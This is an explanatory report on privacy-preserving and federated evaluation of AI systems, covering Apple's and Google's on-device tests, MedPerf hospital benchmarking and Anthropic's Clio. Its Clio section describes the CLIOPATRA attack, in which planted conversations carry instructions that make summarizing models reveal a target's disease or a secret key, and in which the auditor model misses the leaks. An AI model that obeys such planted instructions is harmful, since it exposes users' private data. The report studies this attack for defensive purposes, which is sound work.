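Researchers disagree about whether phones could go back to training their own models. In September 2026, Augenstein and colleagues at Google called it computationally infeasible for the best on-device models, which makers size to just fit in a phone's memory. A month later, Geyko and colleagues reported training on an iPhone 17 Pro with a model about 2,000 times the size of the one in Google's trial. They froze the model at reduced precision and trained only a small add-on. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a full battery charge. With 987 reviews, the battery ran out before training finished.

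So on-device training is possible, at least for a 3-billion-parameter model on an expensive phone. Repeating Google's trial this way would still be hard, because the iPhone allowed training only while the app was open and the screen was on, whereas Google's jobs ran in the background on idle phones. Android is less restrictive, but Geyko and colleagues didn't test it.

Their results also depend heavily on how they are averaged. On a movie-tagging task with 100 users, training on the phone raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points when every question counted equally, but by only 2.7 points when every user counted equally. The eight users with at least 100 past records gained 17 points on average, while those with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. A federated report that pools all test questions would therefore mostly reflect the results of heavy users.

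Google has moved some of Gboard's training off the phone. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data that only publicly logged programs running in enclaves on Google's servers can read. As long as the enclaves are secure, this doesn't count as export. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model in about six days, and phones rarely failed to finish, since they had so little work to do. It can run tests as well as training, but the largest model Google has trained on it so far has 10 million parameters, far fewer than an assistant needs.

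## Apple's system: scoring without an answer key

Google could score its keyboard's predictions against the word the user typed next. Speech recognition has no such answer key. If a user says "call Siobhan" and the phone writes "call Chevonne", the phone has the recording but no correct transcript to compare with its own. Apple faced this problem when it wanted to measure whether using a person's contacts and other personal data improved speech recognition. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes the testing system Apple built and the estimate it used in place of a correct transcript.

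### How a test reaches a phone

The core of the system handles only scheduling, storage and reporting. Each app supplies a plug-in, a piece of code that does the scoring and can run any computation. Apple needed this flexibility because the part of the speech recognizer it personalized was a statistical grammar rather than a neural network. A plug-in could also question an assistant with and without access to its memory. However, Apple built the system for product quality, and the paper reports no safety tests.

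A test runs as follows:

1. Apple publishes task descriptors. Each one specifies which phones a test is for (by model, operating system or type of stored data) and how likely a matching phone should be to run it.
2. A phone that is idle, plugged in and on an unmetered network downloads the descriptors and randomly picks one matching task per plug-in.
3. The phone then downloads the test itself, and the plug-in runs it on stored data. If the user unplugs the phone, the test stops.
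4. The phone sends its result to Apple. The server closes the task after a fixed period or once it has enough results, and ignores any that arrive later.

In Google's 2019 system, the server chose among the phones that checked in. Apple's phones make the random choice themselves, so the server can't pick individual phones that are likely to pass. But Apple writes the descriptors, and a narrow filter in one could exclude the phones that matter most, so an assessor should ask to see the descriptor along with the result.

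Only devices whose owners have opted in can take part, and each must prove to the server that it is genuine. This check keeps out fake devices but doesn't show that the data on a real one are typical. Apple also offers apps a data store that can keep a random sample of interactions, delete them after a set number of days and overwrite the oldest when it is full. If the user opts out, the device erases the store.

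Users can look in their phone's privacy settings to see what it has sent. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) directs users of the current version of iOS to a list called Analytics Data. Few people will read it, but a researcher could use it to check what a test phone reports.

### Stored results and totals

Apple's server removed identifiers such as IP addresses before storing each phone's result as a separate record, which it later deleted. Google's system added up reports in memory and saved only the totals. Paulik and colleagues accepted the extra risk because a few test scores reveal much less than a model update does, and because separate records let each team analyze its results as it liked. An assessor could use such records to draw the histogram of gains and losses that Google's keyboard trial needed, or to check later whether older phones did worse.

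A word error rate reveals little about a user, but a record showing that a phone's assistant gave harmful advice about self-harm after reading its user's memories would be much more sensitive, even without a name. Identifiers arrive with the report, so users also have to trust Apple to remove them. Paulik and colleagues describe adding random noise to model updates but not to test scores, so the scores had no differential privacy guarantee.

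*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by Apple researchers, proposes a design that reveals only totals. Each phone splits its report between two servers. A phone with 4 failures might send 61 to one and −57 to the other. Neither number reveals the phone's result on its own, but the two servers' totals add up to the true total. As long as one server is honest, nobody sees an individual report. Only a random subset of phones reports, and the servers can't tell which ones. Talwar and colleagues calculate that, in a typical case, this random selection can cut epsilon from about 100 to about 1, a very large gain in privacy. The drawback is that an assessor has to choose the totals before the test. If nobody asked the phones to count how many users got worse results, the servers can't work it out afterwards.

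### Estimating errors without a transcript

Some apps get an answer key from normal use. For example, a phone that suggests apps can record which one the user opens. For speech, Paulik and colleagues considered using people's corrections to transcripts, but these cover only the errors that users notice and fix. User ratings of transcripts depend on people's willingness to give them, and different people rate by different standards. Apple instead estimated the errors from the speech recognizer's confidence in each word.

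The standard measure, word error rate, is the smallest number of word changes needed to turn the machine's transcript into the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. If a user says "call Siobhan at noon" and the phone writes "call Chevonne at noon", one word in four is wrong, so the rate is 25%. Apple's estimate for the same request would work like this:

1. A separate confidence model gives each word in the transcript a probability of being right, say 0.98, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.97.
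2. The average is 0.825, which implies that 17.5% of the words are wrong.
3. The recognizer may also have missed some words entirely, and a missing word has no confidence score. To allow for this, Apple adds a constant, ρ. If ρ is 1, the estimate is 18.5%.

For a transcript of n words with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the formula is:

**eWER = 100 × (1 − (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n) + ρ**

The estimate in this example is too low, and estimates for single requests will often be wrong. Over many requests, the errors can cancel out if the confidences are right on average.

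The confidence model relied on evidence such as how well the sounds fitted each word and how long they lasted. Apple excluded evidence that the personal vocabulary could influence. Otherwise, adding "Siobhan" to a phone's vocabulary might raise that word's confidence score even when the user had said something else, making personalization appear to help when it hadn't.

Apple had one central set of recordings with human transcripts, so it could compare the estimate with the true value there. It then ran the estimate on phones, where Apple could see neither the audio nor the transcripts.

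| Where the recordings were | Requests | Actual error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's central set | 3,654 | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Users' phones | 10,000 | unknown | 14.4% |
| Users' phones | 100,000 | unknown | 13.2% |
| Users' phones | 300,000 | unknown | 13.1% |

The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because choosing the right ρ can make any two averages agree, and the paper doesn't say which recordings Apple used to set ρ. The check also covered only simple personalization with contact names, while the full system had about 30 settings. To choose among those settings, Apple needed an estimate that changes when the true error rate changes, and a single matching average can't show that the estimate does this.

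Paulik and colleagues attribute the need for large test sets mainly to noise in the confidence scores, but that noise seems too small to explain the first result from users' phones. Even if every request scored either 0% or 100%, the average of 10,000 independent requests would rarely be off by more than 0.7 percentage points, and this one was 1.3 points above the final figure. Perhaps many requests came from the same phones, or the phones that answered first differed from the rest. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

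A one-point gap remained no matter how many requests Apple added. Paulik and colleagues traced it to the central set, from which recordings containing only background noise had been removed. If the estimate for a noise-only recording is around 60%, these recordings would need to make up only about 2% of requests to raise the average by a point.

Apple could find this cause because it knew how it had built its own test set. The figures alone could mean either that the estimate works badly on real recordings or that real recordings are harder. An outside assessor would need to know what the developer had removed from the central set, and why. The phones arguably gave the more realistic picture, because a user whose phone turns traffic noise into words would call that an error. The true word error rate can't be calculated for such a recording, because there are no spoken words to divide by.

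Apple's final transcripts combined the phone's personalized result with that of a general recognizer on a server, so Apple briefly had the audio of users' requests. To measure the benefit to users, it again used human listeners, who transcribed 3,851 anonymized requests in which the phone's contribution had changed the outcome. In requests that included words from the user's personal vocabulary, the combined system's error rate was 20.1%, compared with 24.4% for the server alone. In the others, it was 14.4%, compared with 14.6%. This is much better evidence than the estimate, but it required people to listen to users' recordings.

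### Confidence in a language model

The same shortcut could fail badly for a modern assistant. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. They asked it factual questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. Its confidence averaged 98.8%, yet 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. Apple's speech formula without ρ would turn that confidence into an estimated error rate of about 1%. (The grader accepted only exact matches with a reference answer, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong.)

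Adding a large ρ would fix the average but wouldn't make the estimate useful. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about 47% of the time, no better than chance, so an assessor couldn't use this confidence to tell a good instance from a bad one. The comparison with speech isn't entirely fair, because Apple's recognizer had a separate model to judge each word, while Pandey and colleagues relied on the language model's stated confidence. Apple could instead use the language model's internal probabilities, which developers can't see.

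It worked better to ask the model the same question five times and check whether the answers agreed. With this method, right answers scored higher than wrong ones 75% of the time on trivia and 79% on math problems. But the phone has to do several times as much computation, and a model that repeats the same mistake still passes. Agreement is even less useful for safety, since an assistant can give the same dangerous instructions all five times.

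Safety tests have an advantage over Apple's speech test because the assessor writes the questions and can send much of the answer key with them. In a test like PS-Bench, the right response to most requests is to refuse. The assessor can't supply a key when the test concerns the user's own material, such as whether a summary of a doctor's letter left out a warning. A person or a program has to read the letter to judge that. Google later used a grading model inside a sealed server for a similar task in its Recorder app.

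Apple also has a way to build a realistic test set without reading anyone's mail. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes using a language model to write many synthetic emails. Phones whose users have opted in compare numerical representations of these emails with those of a few recent real ones and pick the closest match. Apple learns only which synthetic emails phones choose most often, with noise added. It can then use those emails to test its email summaries centrally, where graders can read everything. The method favors common kinds of mail, so it will tend to miss the rare message that causes a dangerous answer. The synthetic emails also don't include any user's memories, so on their own they test the base model.

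### When a better score means a better product

Even with an answer key, a large improvement in a test score can make little difference to users. Apple used its system to tune how it personalized news, including how quickly an article's score should fade with age. Each phone tried random settings on headlines its user had already seen, then reported how well each setting predicted what the user had read. Apple's server chose the most promising range and sent it back to the phones for another round.

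Apple then tried the tuned settings in live A/B tests, which give a new version to some users and the old one to others. The tests ran in its Stocks app, which carries news headlines. The two tuning runs used different definitions of an article the user wanted.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as wanting an article | Tapping the headline | Spending a minimum time in the article |
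| Settings tuned | 6 | 11 |
| Rounds | 6 | 42 |
| Change in prediction error ("loss") | −86% | −23% |
| Change in daily article views | +1.98% | +1.87% |
| Change in daily time in the app | No significant change | +0.90% |

The first run cut prediction error by 86% and the second by 23%, but both led to almost the same increase in articles read. Only the second run increased the time people spent in the app. The change of definition could explain this, because people often tap a headline and leave at once. But the second run also tuned more settings over more rounds, and two runs aren't enough to separate these explanations.

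The prediction error was only a proxy for benefit to readers. It can fall a long way without helping them much, for example if the predicted probabilities become more accurate but the headlines stay in the same order. The stored data also covered only headlines shown under the old settings, so they couldn't be used to measure how users would react to different ones. Similarly, an assessor who hears that harmful answers fell by 86% on a phone-based test should ask what evidence connects that test to actual harm.

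In Apple's later work on app selection, a proxy missed an improvement that a live test found. When somebody asks Siri to play music, a model decides which app to open, or asks the user if it is unsure. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, trained a new version on users' devices. In the on-device test, it opened the right app 89.86% of the time, up from 89.18%, and would have asked the user 1.99% of the time, the same as before. In a two-week live test on about 15 million devices, the new model asked users 15.6% less often, and the share of tasks completed rose by just 0.07%.

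Ji and colleagues don't explain why the on-device test showed no change in how often the model asked. One possible reason is that the stored examples came from occasions when users had given explicit feedback, which may not resemble ordinary requests. The paper also has the words "ABSOLUTE NUMBER" in place of the number of devices with usable data, a figure an assessor would want.

Both companies rely on live tests to catch such problems. Paulik and colleagues say that A/B tests can reveal bias in who takes part, and Bonawitz and colleagues expect theirs to detect a worse model. A safety assessor can't rely on live tests in the same way, because testing a possibly dangerous assistant on people exposes them to the danger. A phone can count how many articles someone reads, but it usually can't detect whether bad advice hurt them.

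### Phones that don't report

In an early Gboard project, Google compared a federated test with live use. The model in *Applied Federated Learning* decided whether to show a search suggestion while someone typed. On phones in the federated test, it raised the share of suggestions people clicked by 17.4% at one setting and 42.2% at a stricter one. In live use the gains were 14.5% and 34.0%, so the federated test overstated them by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

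The paper suggests several causes but doesn't measure them separately. One is that the live model went to phones that didn't meet the test's charging, network and memory conditions. The server also closed a round once 80% of the selected phones had responded, which favored faster phones with better connections.

The time of day affected the score. Most American phones charge at night, so phones that reported during the American day were unusual. Some probably had old batteries that needed a second charge. Many were in India, where phones often came set to US English. The model made larger errors during those hours, so it would have scored worse in a test run only at noon than in one run only at midnight.

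Other measurements suggest how many phones these conditions exclude. Wang, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *FLINT*, checked devices that used a LinkedIn app and found that 70% were on Wi-Fi, 34% had at least 80% battery and 93% had a recent enough operating system. Only 22% met all three conditions. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) analyzes a separate record of 1,000 phones, 213 of which were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 5% of the time.

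Heavy phone users may be among the hardest to reach. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) reports that phones in frequent use check in less often because they are rarely idle. In a simulated training job with realistic conditions, the 30% of devices that participated most did 81% of the computing, compared with 54% without those conditions. People who use an assistant all day probably have the most stored memories, so a test might miss the instances that differ most from the base model.

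*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) simulated devices that reported more often when the model worked well on them. In the worst case, with few devices per test, this led the researchers to choose a model that misclassified 90% of images in a ten-category task, which is no better than guessing. The effect was much smaller on some other datasets.

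Keeping a test open longer can help include phones that are merely busy. Even a phone that is available 5% of the time averages more than an hour a day, which may be enough for a short test over several weeks. Apple's system could close a task as soon as enough results arrived, which would favor the phones available most often because they tend to return results first. An assessor would do better to ask for a fixed closing date.

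Waiting longer doesn't add results from people who never opt in. Suppose 30% of users opt in and 2% of their assistants fail a safety test, while 6% of the other users' assistants would fail. The measured failure rate will be about 2% whether the test reaches ten thousand phones or ten million, but the true rate across all users is 4.8%. In *FLOSS*, Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences are likely because people may refuse when their data are sensitive or when the model serves them badly. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that opt-in could bias Apple's results but don't measure the bias.

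The wording of the request may affect who agrees. Miller reports that the iOS 27 request to share data for training offers two choices, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes coverage saying that human reviewers may see the data. If Apple tied a federated safety test to this switch, anyone who objected to training or human review would also be left out of the test, even though the test might send back only a score. A separate switch for testing might attract a broader group.

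Statisticians often correct for missing people by giving more weight to similar people who are in the data. If older phones make up 40% of all phones but only 20% of reports, each of their reports can count double. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) studied this method for federated training. Correcting only for which enrolled phones were available left an error that further training couldn't remove, because enrolled users differed from everyone else. Matching the enrolled group to known facts about the whole population, such as region or device type, removed part of this error.

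Such weights can correct only for measured traits. Goetze and colleagues go further by asking users how satisfied they are and using the answers to estimate who is missing. This worked in simulations, on the assumption that satisfaction explains how people's data and results affect their willingness to share. The assumption is doubtful for safety, since a user with something to hide may be very satisfied and still refuse. Without a believable model of who refuses, an assessor can still calculate a worst case by assuming that every missing phone would have failed.

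## Hospital benchmarking: sending the test to an organization's own systems

If an organization taking part in a test doesn't report its results, the assessor can call to find out why, which isn't possible with a missing phone. Hospitals are a well-documented example of organizations as participants. They hold the scans that developers of medical AI need for testing, but privacy law restricts sharing them, so researchers send the AI model to the hospital. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an open platform for doing this, which the engineering consortium MLCommons runs. MedPerf measures how well medical models perform, so any lesson for safety tests of assistants is an extrapolation.

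### Who does what

A benchmark committee, which might include clinicians, regulators or patient groups, decides what to test and how to score it. Model owners supply the models, and data owners, such as hospitals, supply the patient data. The platform's server tracks who has run what.

The code travels in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the software it needs to run on different computers. One kind of container prepares the hospital's data, another holds a trained model, and a third computes the scores. A test goes like this:

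1. The committee registers the benchmark, with its preparation code, its scoring code and a sample model. MedPerf's administrator has to approve it.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation code on its own records. The code converts them to a common format, looks for corrupted data and computes summary statistics. The hospital also labels the data, for example by having experts outline tumors on scans.
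3. Model owners submit their models. Each model has to pass a compatibility test and get the committee's approval.
4. The hospital downloads the models, approves them and runs them on its data. The scoring code compares their output with the hospital's labels.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

The scans never leave the hospital. The server receives the scores and, if the hospital agrees, the summary statistics. The models can run without a network connection, which makes it easier for staff to know exactly what a test has produced.

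### Forty-one models at 32 institutions

MedPerf's main trial was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which models outlined three regions of a brain tumor on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Five teams entered models, and the organizers added 36 models from an earlier competition. The test covered 2,625 cases from 32 institutions on six continents, more than four times as many cases as the earlier competition's test set.

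The main score was the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the model's outline overlaps with the expert's:

**Dice = 2 × (volume both marked) / (volume the model marked + volume the expert marked)**

If the model and the expert each mark 100 cubic millimeters and agree on 90 of them, the score is 0.90. Two experts outlining the same tumor score about 0.83 on average.

The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions. At several others the models did noticeably worse, and they failed badly on some individual scans even where the typical score was high. These failures also occurred at institutions that had contributed training data. The best models scored about the same at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among the leading models would therefore have learned more from testing them on its own scans than from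 the overall ranking.

*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a more extreme example from brain tumor research, in which a model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. The article doesn't identify the model or give the number of scans, so it's weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

Zenk and colleagues could tell from the scores where models failed, but often couldn't tell why. They could examine failed cases only where they held the scans centrally. In one such case, the top model had mistaken signs of a different disease for swelling around the tumor. For the other institutions, they had little information about patients or equipment that might have explained a low score.

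The organizers also received more detail than a single average from each institution, because their ranking compared the models on each scan separately. A score for one tumor outline reveals little, but a list of the questions on which a bank's assistant misbehaved could reveal much more about the bank.

### What went wrong

Computing time was a minor problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model and patient. Setting up the software took several weeks, even though the organizers had rehearsed with a few institutions and every site had first tried a reference model. Some IT departments didn't allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organizers converted the entries to another format. The official entries, built on a recommended template, ran everywhere, but some older models didn't work with the graphics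 processors at certain sites. Five institutions ran only some of the models, and the final ranking left out four institutions. The organizers had to solve most problems remotely, by email, video call and shared log files.

MLCommons advertises that MedPerf lets researchers evaluate multiple models in hours instead of months. This claim fits the computing time but not the weeks of setup. Setup may be getting easier. In a later study of treated brain tumors, MLCommons had staff at seven sites test a model on 1,568 scans through a browser interface, and the lead investigator reported no significant support delays. However, the study tested one model instead of 41, and the account comes from an announcement promoting the interface.

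Preparing data is still slow, and Alexandros Karargyris, who leads MedPerf, calls it a major bottleneck. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) points out that MedPerf has no complete, general way to convert different hospitals' records into a common form, so each benchmark's creators must supply their own preparation code.

The labels had problems too. After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share their labels for 1,201 patients. One of the organizers checked them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. Excluding these cases didn't change the results significantly. Nobody did the same check at the other 16 institutions. At many sites, AI models had also drafted the outlines, which experts then corrected. Those models were trained on data from the same series of competitions as the models being tested, so the scores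 may be somewhat too high.

Errors at this rate would distort the results far more in a test for rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of questions, and the grader misjudges 10% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers will be about 12%, and more than 80% of the apparent failures will be grading mistakes.

Zenk and colleagues suggest finding bad labels by sorting scans by how well a leading model agrees with the expert. When they did this, the lowest fifth contained 54% of the major errors. A hospital could use this method to choose which labels to recheck without sharing them. Rechecking only the lowest fifth would still miss almost half of the major errors, and correcting only the labels the model disagreed with would favor that model.

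### How organizations differ from phones

Each organization affects the result much more than a single phone does. FeTS had 32 participants, while Google's keyboard trial had hundreds of thousands of phones, so random noise large enough to hide one participant would distort the FeTS total far more. But the FeTS organizers knew each participant by name, so they could see which model had failed at which institution, ask for the log files and try again.

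Organizations also have staff who can notice that a test has loaded the wrong files or that a score makes no sense. In the 2023 version of MedPerf, an outsider had to trust those staff to have run the right code on suitable data, and Karargyris and colleagues listed hardware attestation as a future feature. Mitchell reports that MedPerf can now run in attested enclaves on Google Cloud, where neither the hospital nor Google can see the model's code or the patient data during the test. However, the hospital has to move its scans off its own machines, and it could still supply unrepresentative ones.

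Hospitals have their own financial and legal interests in benchmarking. Karargyris and colleagues note that hospitals pay to prepare the data and bear much of the legal and reputational risk, while the AI developer may collect most of the financial benefit. Agreements to share data often take several months to negotiate. MedPerf keeps the data local and offers standard terms, which should reduce these burdens but gives hospitals little reward for taking part.

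Letting an organization approve results before uploading them protects patients, but it also lets the organization hide bad results. Suppose ten companies test the same assistant. Eight find harmful answers to 2% of questions and two find 12%, for an average of 4%. If the two with bad results keep them private, the published average is 2%. A company might withhold its score to avoid trouble with its regulator. Another might readily report a bad score while negotiating a discount from the provider.

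An assessor could reduce this problem by having companies agree before the test to release their scores, with exceptions only for specific privacy reasons. The assessor should also report how many companies enrolled and how many uploaded results. MedPerf's server already records which models and datasets belong to a benchmark and which combinations have results, so its records would show which results are missing.

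### Testing an assistant with company memory

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant that remembers its projects, clients and past conversations with employees. MedPerf's division of labor carries over well. A committee could define the test, the bank could run it on its own systems, and its staff could check the scores before releasing them. The main difference from MedPerf is what stays the same from site to site.

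| | Hospital test | Company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Identical at every site | Same base model, different memory |
| Test items | The hospital's own scans | The assessor's questions |
| Answer key | Local experts' outlines | Mostly the assessor's scoring rules |
| Likely reasons for a gap between sites | Patients, scanners, labels | Memory, settings, connected tools |

In MedPerf, hospitals run a fixed model on local data, so the committee can examine the model thoroughly beforehand. With the assistant, part of the model is also local, namely its memory. The committee can try the test on an invented company's memory, but problems caused by the bank's real memory will appear only at the bank. Zenk and colleagues recommend multi-site testing as a second phase, after a smaller central competition. It makes sense to test the assistant in the same order, with invented memories first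 and real tenants afterwards.

MedPerf could measure the paired difference by treating the assistant with the bank's memory and the assistant without it as two models on the same test. The preparation code would also need to make a frozen copy of the memory so that staff can repeat the test later.

The assessor can avoid much of the labeling trouble by writing most of the answer key. But only the bank knows which employees may see a given client's file, so its staff would have to write the answers for testing whether the assistant reveals files to the wrong people.

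Keeping everything on site is also harder. Hospitals in the FeTS challenge downloaded each model, but leading assistants generally run on the provider's servers. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can support such models through a container that passes requests to the provider. The test then needs a network connection, and any memories in the prompts leave the bank. This counts as export if the provider can read the prompts, even though employees cause the same exposure every day when they use the assistant. The bank can then no longer guarantee that only scores leave the site.

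To check a run properly, the bank's staff may need to read the questions and answers, but some answers will draw on what a colleague told the assistant in confidence. If the test concerns dangerous capabilities, the assessor may not want the staff to see the questions at all. Hiding the questions and answers would solve both problems, but then the staff could check little beyond whether the test had finished.

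### The nearest cases so far

A brief search found no provider or outside assessor that had tested an assistant with company memory inside a customer's tenant in 2025 or 2026, though such tests may exist under confidentiality agreements. Two public projects come close.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project in Singapore that paired 17 organizations with outside testing firms. The firms tested whole applications, nearly all already live, rather than the underlying models. Thirteen of the applications looked up documents before answering, as an assistant with company memory does. One firm, Vulcan, tried to make a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot reveal confidential intellectual property. This tested how an assistant behaves with real company information, which is close to what a safety assessor would want.

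However, each organization chose the risks that mattered most to it, most often inaccurate answers, and none chose a dangerous capability as a main risk. Testers mostly wrote new questions for each application because standard tests don't cover a company's own documents, so the scores wouldn't be comparable across companies. The organizers didn't ask for the scores because they wanted to learn how organizations test. According to the OECD, the project became a continuing program in July 2025.

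Google's pilot is closer to a safety assessment but has no tenant. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes outside organizations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testing a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave on Google Cloud. The enclave hides the model's weights from the testers and their questions from Google. A similar arrangement might also hide an assessor's questions from a bank's staff. The announcement mentions no customer data or memory. If a bank were added as a tenant, it would be a third party with secrets, since it would want to keep its memory from both Google and the testers.

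## Clio and the attack on it: why totals and summaries can still leak

The systems described so far protect people partly by reporting only scores and totals. This protection can fail, and the best-documented case is Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. Clio wasn't built to test dangerous capabilities, and it isn't federated, because the conversations are already on Anthropic's servers. But it produces a list of groups of conversations, with a description and count for each, which is close to what an assessor would want to know about a million personalized assistants.

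### How Clio summarizes conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Each answer is called a facet, and the model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers into clusters.
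3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short summary, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. Another model, the auditor, checks each summary and removes any that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to rich text, so they measured leakage instead. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the cluster summaries. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* cites such tests as validation that the outputs contain no identifiable private information. But the tests measured only what Clio leaks when nobody is trying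 to make it leak.

### The attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) describes an attack meant to make Clio reveal which disease a particular person discussed with an assistant. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size, and can open accounts, talk to the assistant and read the published summaries.

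The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them all in the same cluster. If each cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, the attacker can meet that minimum with 49 planted ones and the target's. The minimum is meant to hide each person among others, but here the target is the only real user in the cluster. The planted text also contains instructions meant to make the summarizing model reveal what the target said.

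Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They invented 100 medical conversations and mixed each one with 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection. The table shows how often the attacker named the right disease. In the last two columns, the attacker answered only when a summary revealed the disease.

| Models running Clio | Right without seeing summaries | Right with summaries, guessing if unsure | Answered when free to abstain | Share of those answers that were right |
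|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22% | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 22% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 22% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 22% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 65%", comes from Qwen. The Claude figure of 17% is more relevant to Anthropic, which wrote Clio's prompts for Claude. The perfect score in that row is based on only 17 answers, so the attacker's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 84%, which would still be enough to harm someone.

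The attack got much weaker as the number of conversations grew. In tests with Claude, an attacker who knew five symptoms learned the disease in 26% of cases among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's published studies have used between 250,000 and a few million conversations. But a promise of privacy covers every user, so a 2% failure rate still breaks it.

The method also works outside medicine. In a second test, the attacker knew a company's name and the type of app it was building, and recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 coding conversations. Those conversations included an instruction for the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to remain after the first step.

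### Which protections failed

Clio's first protection, the instruction to leave out private details, often failed before the attacker did anything. Claude's answers about the medical conversations still mentioned the disease in 49% of cases.

The auditor did even worse, flagging none of the 163 summaries across the four model families that revealed the target's disease. It gave its top privacy score to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age, gender and common illnesses are generic facts. Combined, these generic facts can identify one person. Replacing the auditor with a newer Claude model didn't help.

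Human reviewers might do better, so Annamalai and colleagues also tried a disguised version of the attack that produces harmless-looking summaries. With Claude, it worked in 25% of cases, compared with 26% for the open version. They didn't test it on human reviewers.

The experiment's copy of Clio enforced a minimum number of conversations, but Anthropic's system also requires a minimum number of accounts. A real attacker would therefore need many accounts, which is harder but not impossible. Tamkin and colleagues report finding networks of automated accounts on Claude.

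### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was and said it was exploring fixes such as better filtering. Anthropic then widened access to the tool, now named Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only clusters and counts, which Anthropic later published.

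Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker wouldn't know the study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review.

Sampling is a serious obstacle to the attack. If a study uses one conversation in every thousand, the attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the study. The target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, however many the attacker plants. The attacker's chances are better if the target discusses the same illness every day. Sampling also gives little protection in a small study that includes nearly everyone, such as a test of one company's assistants.

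Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the published clusters. The team linked one cluster to a popular open source project but identified nobody. This is good evidence that the published data are hard to exploit by reading alone, but little evidence about planted conversations, because Anthropic's threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published material. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design early enough to plant conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which would make planting harder but still possible.

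### Urania: a guarantee and its cost

Differential privacy protects against planted conversations because it limits the effect of any one conversation, no matter what the others contain. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the same task as Clio. The system finds cluster centers with a differentially private method and adds noise to the cluster sizes. Each sampled conversation then contributes at most five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the top keywords to a language model, which writes the summary without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

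Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio that had no minimum cluster size and no auditor. The table shows how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. Each epsilon is the total across all the private steps.

| Epsilon (smaller is more private) | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

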